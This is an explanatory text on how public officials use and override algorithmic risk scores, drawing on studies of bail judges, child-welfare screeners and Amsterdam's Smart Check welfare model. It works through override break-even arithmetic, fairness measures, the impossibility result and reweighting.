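Officials have professional knowledge that most people in the apartment experiments lacked for judging the model's price, and they seem to rely less on the software. In the child-welfare study, people with no screening experience said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for the screeners. Findings about how closely lay people follow a model are therefore a poor guide to how closely officials will.

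Expertise doesn't remove the problem, though. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians also struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI system's suggestions. EU Policy Lab (2025) found that hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany followed an AI system's advice equally often whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair.

The finding about distraction is more likely to apply to benefits officials, because they may have dozens of variables to read and only a few minutes per file. But none of these experiments compared benefits officials who could see the weights with others who could not. An office could test this by planting files with known errors and showing the weights for a random half of them. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 390 files in each half. Reviewing all 780 would take 78 hours at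 six minutes each, so an office that spends 100 hours a month on flagged files would have to spread the test over several months.

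## What happens when officials can override

Officials who can override a model's flags will clear some applications that the model flagged wrongly, but also some that contain serious errors. Suppose the invented benefits office refuses all 1,000 flagged applications each month unless an official clears them. Officials clear 300, 240 of them rightly and 60 wrongly. Wrongful refusals fall from 600 to 360, missed cases rise from 200 to 260, and the total number of wrong decisions falls from 800 to 620.

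### When overrides do more good than harm

That total treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a missed case does five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the 240 correct overrides prevent 240 units of harm and the 60 mistaken ones add 300, so the office would do better to forbid overrides altogether.

To find the break-even point, let *c* be the harm from one missed case divided by the harm from one wrongful refusal, and let *q* be the share of overrides that are correct. Each correct override saves one unit of harm and each mistaken one costs *c* units, so overrides do good on balance when q > c(1 − q), which rearranges to

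q > c / (1 + c).

When *c* is 5, officials have to be right more than 83% of the time, and these officials are right only 80% of the time. When *c* is 1, they have to be right more than 50% of the time. The figures used earlier, £200 lost on a faulty claim and £300 of harm from a wrongful refusal, make *c* two-thirds, so officials would have to be right more than 40% of the time. An office that hasn't chosen a value for *c* can't tell whether its officials' overrides help.

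When an official stops an application that the model passed, a correct override saves *c* units and a mistaken one loses one unit. For these overrides to help on balance, the share that are correct only has to exceed 1 / (1 + c), or 17% when *c* is 5.

Overrides that pass this test may still not be worth allowing, because the office could also clear 300 applications by raising the score at which it flags them. Suppose 250 of the 300 lowest-scoring flagged applications contain no serious error. Raising the threshold to clear all 300 would then be right for those 250 and wrong for the other 50.

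| | Wrongful refusals | Missed cases | Total errors | Harm if c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 600 | 200 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Officials clear 300 | 360 | 260 | 620 | 1,660 |
| Higher threshold clears 300 | 350 | 250 | 600 | 1,600 |

The officials reduce errors, but a higher threshold would reduce them slightly more and take none of the officials' time. So the fairest test of officials is whether their decisions produce fewer errors than using the score alone to clear the same number of people.

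### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this test to judges in a large American city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based algorithm gave each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and another for the risk of missing a court date. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, which amounts to 18% of all recommendations.

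These overrides are hard to judge because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody can observe whether releasing them would have been safe. The researchers used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves when released. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released as many people as each judge did.

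Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. For 69% of the judges, choosing whom to release at random would have given better results, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. The version of the paper published in 2025 repeats the main findings.

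The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and had similar experience. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were less likely to be in this better group, and no other background characteristic clearly predicted performance. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

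These results depend on the extrapolation across judges, although several other extrapolation methods gave similar answers. They also depend on the assumption that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, which is what the law in that city requires. The same method would be harder to apply to a caseworker who has to weigh hardship against cost, because the goal is less clear-cut.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results more favourable to the judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in which a judge either required cash bail or released the person without a deposit. The researchers calculated a risk score and a recommendation for every case but showed them to the judge in only about half, chosen at random. Because the choice was random, both halves should contain the same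 share of people who would offend if released, which allows a fair comparison of the judge's mistakes with and without the score.

Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. The judge followed it slightly more often, but was not clearly better at choosing when to override it. The recommendation alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. Llama 3, an older language model, also made harsher decisions than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.

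The algorithm outperformed most judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues, but the tool in Dane County did worse than the judge. Different thresholds may partly explain this. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, whereas the judge required it in about 25%, so some of the tool's extra mistakes may come from a strict threshold rather than a poor ranking of defendants.

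The comparison also depends on how bad each error is considered to be. For new violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues could show that the judge did better than the tool only if missing one such crime is less than about three times as bad as one unnecessary demand for cash bail. Many people would put the ratio higher, and at higher ratios the data don't show whether the judge or the tool is better.

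### Child-protection screeners

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault created a rare test of whether officials notice wrong scores. Since August 2016, a tool has given hotline screeners a score from 1 to 20 when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. The score reflects the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

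For some time, the software wrongly read certain records as zero, so screeners saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what screeners did. The study covers 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Screeners investigated 66% of all cases labeled "mandatory", but only 57% of those mislabeled that way. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and only 15% of the second, which suggests that the screeners had noticed a real difference between the groups.

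This is good evidence that the screeners were not simply obeying the score. But they still investigated most of the families whom the tool had wrongly labelled "mandatory", even though they could look up the correct records. "Wrongly" here means that the displayed score differed from the model's intended score, which could also have been a poor guide to a child's safety.

Later work on Allegheny has looked at racial disparities. According to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the tool would have led to investigations of 68% of the Black children and 50% of the white children reported between August 2016 and May 2018 if nobody had been able to override it. Screeners narrowed this gap. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues reran the calculations in an *Extended Analysis* (2022), and the main finding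 held. In a paper accepted in May 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that introducing the tool had reduced racial disparities. Both findings can be true, since screeners using the tool could produce smaller disparities than either the tool alone or screeners without it.

The strongest evidence that officials can do well with a risk score comes from a Colorado county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate, and could see a risk score for a random share of them. Children in families whose score was available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than other children in the trial. A broader index of possible maltreatment also improved, but that result was only just statistically significant.

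The workers achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, not by following the score. They investigated about as many families as before and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children. The score summarised a family's history but didn't take the new allegation into account. Grimon and Mills suggest that this summary saved workers effort and let them concentrate on what had changed in the family. Their simulations indicate that the score alone would probably have done worse. This evidence is weaker than the trial's results, because the trial had no group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone.

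Other child-protection agencies have seen smaller effects. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county where a technical limitation meant that teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. In about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports, had no such effect on higher-risk ones, and made less difference as time went on. (Vaithianathan also helps to develop such tools, including the one in the Colorado trial.)

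*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports, some with access to a score. The transcripts show only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said that the model gave too much weight to history or lacked context. In the Colorado trial, workers could add context that the model lacked, but in these meetings the missing context may also have been a convenient reason to dismiss any score they disliked.

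### Why screeners may do better than judges

Screeners in Allegheny overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, while most bail judges made things worse. These findings are compatible, because overriding wrong scores more often doesn't guarantee that overrides help. Suppose officials at the invented office override 43% of wrongful flags, the rate at which Allegheny screeners rejected mistaken "mandatory" labels, and 30% of correct flags. With 600 wrongful and 400 correct flags, they would make 258 correct overrides and 120 mistaken ones, so 68% would be correct. These overrides would help overall if a missed case is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, but not if it is three times as bad.

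If the office improves its model so that only 100 of its 1,000 flags are wrongful, the same officials make 43 correct overrides and 270 mistaken ones. They can tell wrongful flags from correct ones as well as before, but their overrides now do more harm than good, even if both kinds of error count equally. When a model improves, officials who used to help can start to make decisions worse unless they also override less often.

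The two jobs also involve different information. An Allegheny screener hears the allegation and can look up the family's records, so a score based on a false zero conflicts with facts the screener has. Judges in the bail study generally decided before the hearing, from a report that contained the algorithm's inputs and some additional details. They had to forecast how someone would behave and had little to check the forecast against. The additional details helped a few judges and misled most of the others.

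This suggests that a benefits office should treat overrides differently depending on the reason for them. The letter from our applicant's former employer shows that the tax record is out of date, a fault much like the one in Allegheny. An official who clears another applicant because she "seems honest" is making the kind of judgment that most of the bail judges failed at.

Experience may also matter. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), Cheng and Chouldechova found that less experienced hotline workers made decisions closer to the score than senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues had already asked whether screeners trained after the tool's introduction would spot wrong scores as well as their predecessors. A newcomer who stays close to an accurate score may make fewer mistakes than a confident veteran. But an agency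 with high staff turnover could gradually lose the people best able to notice a fault.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias can lead an official to act on a wrong flag or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow a system's output when it matches a stereotype or an existing belief, and to reject it otherwise. An official with automation bias would refuse our applicant whoever she was, while one who adheres selectively might refuse her if she were an immigrant but read the employer's letter more carefully if she were not.

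Overall override rates can hide selective adherence. Suppose an office flags 500 people in each of two groups, and 300 of the flags in each group are wrong. Officials clear 250 people in the first group and 50 in the second. The overall override rate is 30%, which looks like independent judgment, but the office has wrongly refused at least 250 people in the second group, compared with as few as 50 in the first. To detect this, an office has to compare override rates between groups whose flags are equally accurate.

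Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) tested for both tendencies in three Dutch experiments. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed advice from an algorithm no more closely than the same advice from a human expert. Participants in the second also showed selective adherence, meaning they were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

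In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants also followed the algorithm no more closely than the expert, but they showed no selective adherence. The researchers suspect this was because the experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, when Dutch civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last or apply elsewhere. Comparing the algorithm with a human expert is also a weak test for automation bias, because it would miss the bias in someone who trusts bad advice equally from both sources.

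In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), an American experiment, Green and Chen asked members of the public online to predict how defendants would behave before trial. Seeing an algorithm's prediction made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm, and its advice tended to raise their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. By contrast, an early analysis of the Dane County trial, which studied a working judge, found no substantial effect on racial differences (Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). It also found hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

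People may also override the wrong cases even when they aren't prejudiced. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people chose between a prediction from an algorithm and one from another participant. Some had to accept the prediction they chose, while others could adjust it. Two-thirds preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate person, and the option to adjust its prediction raised that share by seven percentage points. But participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, so on balance the option to adjust made decisions worse.

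An agency that lets people override a system could therefore win acceptance for it but lose accuracy. The participants were not professionals, though, and unlike caseworkers, they had no file to consult. Sele and Chugunova expect the trade-off to depend on how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the person is, and whether the person can examine the information behind a recommendation.

### What overriding costs the official

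An official who accepts a flag can usually move on to the next file. Overriding it may mean writing an explanation, falling behind a target or persuading a supervisor. If each override takes six extra minutes to justify, 300 overrides add 30 hours to the 100 hours officials already spend on flagged files. An official with a target of ten files an hour could review another file in the time it takes to justify one override.

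Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for immigration enforcement. Officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and the Guardian reported on in November 2024. Even if a person reviewed every recommendation, as the Home Office said, this rule gave reviewers who were unsure and short of time a reason to accept.

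A recommendation can also change who takes the blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who released them against an algorithm's advice is more exposed to blame than one who followed it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation makes a lenient decision less risky for the judge.

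Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards. Greater public scrutiny made the judges more compliant, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so the judges' decisions were not noticeably better.

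Some friction can still be useful if it discourages the overrides most likely to be mistaken. Suppose the invented office requires a written reason for each override, and its officials drop 100 of their 300 overrides. If they drop the ones they are least sure of, they might be left with 175 correct overrides and 25 mistaken ones. About 88% would then be correct, enough to pass the test even when a missed case is five times as bad as a wrongful refusal. But if the busiest officials drop theirs because they lack the time to write reasons, the share of correct overrides stays at 80%, and 80 more people with sound applications are refused.

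Screeners in Allegheny needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" label, but they still rejected a third of them. In the bail study, court officers also needed a supervisor's approval to recommend an override. They recommended overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly always for detention instead of release. Requiring approval may do little to restrain overrides that make a decision harsher, since a supervisor may fear a crime by a released defendant more than an unnecessary detention.

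An office that wants reasons on record could ask officials for a one-sentence reason both when they accept the system's recommendation and when they override it. This takes more time in total, but officials can no longer avoid writing a reason by accepting.

### What a low override rate can mean

Advisers in Poland almost never overrode the software that sorted job-seekers into three categories. They changed the category in 0.58% of cases, or about 1 in 170, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the digital rights group Panoptykon. Deference is a plausible explanation because some managers discouraged changes, but the low rate doesn't prove that advisers were deferring or that the categories were right.

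A low override rate can mean that the model makes few mistakes or that officials miss most of them. If officials override 20 of 1,000 flags, perhaps only 20 were wrong and they caught them all, or perhaps 600 were wrong and they missed 580. A high rate is also ambiguous, because officials could be correcting a bad model's mistakes or overturning a good model's correct flags.

Agreement is also a poor measure of influence, because officials often agree with a score they haven't seen. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge didn't see it and 76% when the judge did, a difference of only about six percentage points. A benefits office could make the same comparison by hiding the score in a random sample of files.

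It would still need to know who was right. The simplest way to find out is to have experienced staff re-examine a random sample of the flags that officials upheld and another of the flags they overrode. In the invented office, 360 of the 700 upheld flags are wrongful, so a sample of 100 should include about 51 wrongful flags. A sample of 100 overrides should include about 20 mistaken ones. The reviewers shouldn't know whether officials upheld or overrode a flag, or they may go along with the first decision.

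### Giving officials a budget of overrides

Rationing overrides is one way to limit poor ones without banning overrides altogether. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) worked out how a caseworker should use a fixed number of overrides over a fixed period. Each override used now leaves one fewer for later, so the caseworker should override only if the gain in the present case is at least as large as the expected value of saving the override. The required gain is smaller when the caseworker has more overrides left.

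Suppose an official has one override left and two files to go. Overriding a file has a 50% chance of preventing harm, and when it does, it prevents £400 of harm on average. Saving the override for the second file is therefore worth £200, so the official should use it on the first file only if that would prevent more than £200 of harm. If every useful override prevents exactly £400, the official should use it on the first file whenever it would help, which is half the time. Suppose instead that nine in ten useful overrides prevent £100 of harm and one in ten prevents £3,100. The average is still £400, but the official should now use the override on the first file only when it would prevent £3,100, which is 5% of the time.

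The paper's main theorem generalizes this point. Under its assumptions, doubling the gains from every override leaves the best rate of overriding unchanged, because the value of waiting doubles too. The best rate depends on how unequal the gains are. Officials should wait for the most important cases when a few matter far more than the rest, but they may as well override early when the gains are similar.

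Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from 2008 to 2014 in St. Louis, where caseworkers placed homeless households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. No algorithm advised the caseworkers, so the researchers inferred a standard rule from past placements and counted deviations from it as overrides. When the rule assigned a household to transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to send it to a shelter instead if more people had recently left transitional housing. They also deviated from the rule more often on Mondays. Both patterns fit the idea that officials ration their discretion, but staffing and the mix of cases could also explain the Monday increase. St. Louis had no limit on overrides, so the study can't show whether one would improve decisions.

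A strict override budget could do serious damage in a benefits office. If the system wrongly flagged 600 people a month and officials could override only 100 decisions, at least 500 people would be wrongly refused even if officials never made a mistake. The budget would also run out fastest when a data fault made overrides most necessary. Once it ran out, officials would have no authority to change a decision, so their review would no longer count as meaningful under European law.

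An office could avoid the worst of this by limiting overrides based on general impressions but not factual corrections. It could also give more freedom to officials whose past overrides have proved correct, since Angelova and colleagues found that a judge's performance in one half of the data helped predict performance in the other. But their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to rank the judges reliably, even with hundreds of cases each. If a caseworker makes 20 overrides a month and 80% are correct, the office would need about a year of records to distinguish that caseworker from a colleague who is right 65% of the time.

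## How people train, test and tune the model

The people who build a model make most of their choices before launch, when mistakes are still easy to correct, whereas officials override decisions one at a time.

### Six choices before launch

The invented benefits office has to settle six things before its model scores anyone:

- *What to predict.* The office wants to find serious errors, but it can only train the model on what somebody recorded. If the label is "an official opened an investigation" and not "the investigation found an error", the model will learn whom officials suspect.
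- *Which past cases to learn from.* Investigated files have known outcomes, but officials picked them because they looked suspicious. A random sample would represent applicants better, but only 6 files in 100 would contain a serious error, so the office would have to check many more.
- *Who labels them.* One official may treat an undeclared £50 gift as a serious error and another may not. The office can have both label the same files and see how often they agree.
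- *Which variables to allow.* Leaving out nationality may achieve little if a proxy for it remains. City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for the city's own developers, gives the example of postcode in a school admissions model.
- *Which errors to equalise.* The office may want its mistakes to fall evenly on different groups, but there are several ways to measure this, and they can give opposite answers.
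- *Where to set the threshold.* The right place depends on what the scores mean, which depends in turn on the past cases.

### Active learning

If officials need three hours to check a file thoroughly, labelling 1,000 files takes 3,000 hours. *Active learning* is a way to train a good model with fewer labels by having the software select which cases people label.

In the most common version, officials label a small batch of files, perhaps 200, and the office trains a rough model on them. The model estimates the chance of a serious error in every unlabelled file, and officials check and label the files closest to 50%, where its estimates are least certain. If three files had estimates of 3%, 52% and 96%, an official would label the one at 52%, because the model is probably right about the other two. The office retrains the model with the new labels and repeats the process until it runs out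 of time or the model stops improving on a separate set of test cases.

Choosing which files to check can greatly reduce the number of checks in an ideal case. Suppose 1,000 files differ only in the size of the income gap, and every gap above some unknown amount means a serious error. An official who sorts the files by gap and checks the middle one learns which half contains the cut-off. By repeating this with the remaining files, the official finds the cut-off after about ten checks. Real files don't divide so cleanly, so the reduction is smaller.

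The method misses some of the model's mistakes. If the model gives our applicant's file a 90% chance of containing an error because of her outdated tax record, the software won't pick that file for labelling, so nobody will correct the mistake. Officials are also likely to disagree about the files near 50%, which makes those labels less reliable. Roughly half of those files will contain errors, compared with 6% of all applications, so the office should label a random sample too. Labelling can also burden applicants, who may have to hand over bank statements because the model's estimate was near 50%.

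### Smart Check's labels and past cases

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) points out that few deployed systems of this kind have been independently evaluated, but Amsterdam gave journalists its code and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. They analyse these in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

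Normally, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening. Its flags led to investigations, not automatic refusals. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

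The model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", a vaguer label than "contains a serious error", and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. This required no new investigations, unlike active learning or a random sample, but the model could learn only about people whom officials had chosen to investigate. Sennay Ghebreab, an academic whom the city consulted, also warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with more fraud.

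### Fifteen variables and a threshold of 0.56

Smart Check used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which shows each variable's effect as a curve.

Some of these exclusions came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After the council objected, the city cut the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, such as age. But the council also doubted that the city should build the model, and it withdrew after six months. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end, and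 that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thinks the council would never have approved. The city continued the project despite the council's opposition.

Smart Check sent applicants who scored above 0.56 for investigation. A score of 0.56 probably meant much less than a 56% chance that an application was worth investigating, because more than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people.

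Suppose that half of the training cases but only 7% of real applications are worth investigating. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. The odds for an average case are 1 in the training data but 0.07 / 0.93, or 0.075, among real applicants. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives the odds for a real applicant with that score, which are 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. For a real chance of 56%, the threshold would have to be about 0.94. This calculation rests on the doubtful assumption that investigated people resemble other applicants with the same label, but it shows how far off a threshold can be when the training cases don't match the people the model will score.

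### Four measures of fairness

Fairness measures compare a model's results between groups. They use four counts: correct flags, or true positives (TP); wrongful flags (FP); people the model correctly leaves alone, or true negatives (TN); and missed cases (FN). Lighthouse Reports gives these results for Smart Check's original version:

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
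| Wrong among the flagged | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged as a share of the group | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged among the blameless | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model flagged 44% of those who were not Dutch and 26% of those who were, so by the last measure it treated non-Dutch applicants much worse. But by the second measure it treated Dutch applicants worse, because a larger share of its flags on them were wrong.

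Out of 1,000 people in each group, the model flagged 346 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. Wrongly flagged people were a smaller share of those flagged in the non-Dutch group, but a larger share of the blameless, because the figures imply that only 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were blameless, compared with 530 of the Dutch. The rest, 60% of the non-Dutch and 47% of the Dutch, were labelled as worth investigating. With rates this high, the table presumably describes people whom someone had already picked out for a check, not ordinary applicants.

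The City of Amsterdam helps its developers choose a fairness measure with a "fairness tree", a series of questions adapted from the University of Chicago. One question is whether the model leads to help or to punishment. The tree directs developers to measures of missed cases if the model leads to help, such as a subsidy, and to measures of wrongful flags if it leads to punishment. The options for punishment are the last three measures in the table.

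The city chose to equalise the share of each group that is wrongly flagged, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly. It decided against equalising the share of flags that are wrong because it considered that measure too narrowly concerned with efficiency. But a model could pass the city's test and still treat blameless non-Dutch applicants in a way they might think unfair. If it wrongly flagged 15% of both groups in the table, it would pass perfectly, yet it would flag 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 28% of blameless Dutch ones.

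Darapaneni and colleagues suggest that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, while equal rates of wrongful flags among innocent people may matter most for a decision to detain someone. Smart Check falls between the two because its second look could include an unannounced home visit.

Developers using the fairness tree must also decide whether they trust their labels, and the tree leads to a measure based on error rates only if they do. Amsterdam had admitted that its labels were subjective. If caseworkers misjudged whether some applications deserved investigation, every figure in the table except the flag rate is wrong to some extent.

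### What the impossibility result rules out

Could a better model have satisfied all of these measures? In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that they are connected by an equation. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who really are worth investigating. Let FDR be the share of flags that are wrong, FPR the share of blameless people flagged, and FNR the share of real cases missed. Then

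FPR = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same FDR and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ, so the model can't equalise all three rates. According to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), this kind of conflict arises only when base rates differ and the model can't perfectly separate the real cases from the rest.

The argument grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. As *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) recounts, the company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning a given score implied the same risk in either group. Both sides could be right because they were using different measures.

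The theorem shows only that certain measures can't all be equal across groups at once, so every gap can still shrink. Lighthouse Reports goes further, writing that if the true rates differ, reducing bias by one definition will "always result in increased bias" by another. But suppose better data had let Amsterdam halve its wrongful flags in both groups without losing any correct ones. The gap in flag rates would fall from 18.5 percentage points to 16.5, the gap in the share of flags that are wrong from 6.3 to 4.7, the gap in the city's chosen measure from 4.0 to 2.0, and the gap in flag rates among the blameless from 18.0 to 9.0.

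Two of the three rates in the equation can also be exactly equal across groups, if the office accepts a difference in the third. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 people, with 400 real cases in the first and 200 in the second. The model flags 150 people in the first group, 90 of them correctly, and 200 in the second, 120 of them correctly. In both groups, 40% of flags are wrong and 10% of blameless people are flagged. But the model misses 78% of the real cases in the first group and only 40% in the second. A welfare office might accept that difference, but a hospital screening for cancer could not.

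An office faces a real conflict when it can't improve its model and can adjust it only by moving thresholds or record weights. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of equal flag rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) tries to avoid this by requiring the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates, instead of requiring both properties of a single output.

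Another option is to keep the scores and give each group its own threshold. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, the two groups' base rates are 50% and 30%, and lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, matching the first group's. This equalizes the rates by wrongly flagging more people. It also treats two people with the same score differently because of their group, which could itself be unlawful discrimination.

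In Amsterdam, the true base rates may not have differed. The city tested its caseworkers as well as the model, which offices rarely do, and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones, and women than men. The difference by nationality alone could have produced the gap in the labels. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 applicants in each group are worth investigating, and caseworkers find 40 of them. They also wrongly investigate 45 Dutch applicants and 27 non-Dutch ones. Of the people investigated, 40 of 85 Dutch applicants (47%) and 40 of 67 non-Dutch applicants (60%) were worth investigating. These rates match Smart Check's figures, even though both groups in the example have the same base rate.

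A model trained on the records of past investigations would learn to rate people like the non-Dutch applicants as riskier, because caseworkers had been too suspicious of the Dutch. This is only one possible explanation. Caseworkers may also have labelled non-Dutch applicants too harshly, or the rates may really have differed. The records can't show which explanation is right, but checking a random sample of all applications could.

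### Reweighting the past cases

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

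The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct this. They turned to *reweighting*, which changes the record weights of past cases and leaves every label alone. The standard formula, from the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders, is

record weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both.

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. In this invented example there are 1,000 past cases, of which 500 were worth investigating:

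| Group and label | Actual cases | Expected if unrelated | Record weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 250 | 300 | 1.20 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 350 | 300 | 0.86 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 250 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 150 | 200 | 1.33 |

Before reweighting, 42% of the Western cases and 63% of the non-Western cases were labelled worth investigating. After reweighting, the share was 50% in both groups, so nationality no longer predicted the label.

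Amsterdam probably used this formula. Lighthouse Reports says the city raised the weights of Western applicants who were worth investigating and non-Western applicants who were not, and lowered the weights of the other two groups. These changes are in the same directions as those in the table. The city's handbook also recommends Kamiran and Calders' method. But the handbook is general guidance and isn't about Smart Check, and Lighthouse Reports doesn't give the formula or the values of the weights, so the city could have set them some other way.

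Reweighting moves scores towards the overall average. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show how this works in a logistic regression that includes group membership as a variable. In the invented example, reweighting multiplies the odds for every Western applicant by 1.4 and those for every non-Western applicant by 0.6. A Western applicant's score of 50% rises to 58%, and a non-Western applicant's score of 60% falls to 47%. With a threshold of 56%, the office would now investigate the Western applicant instead of the non-Western one, although nothing about either has changed.

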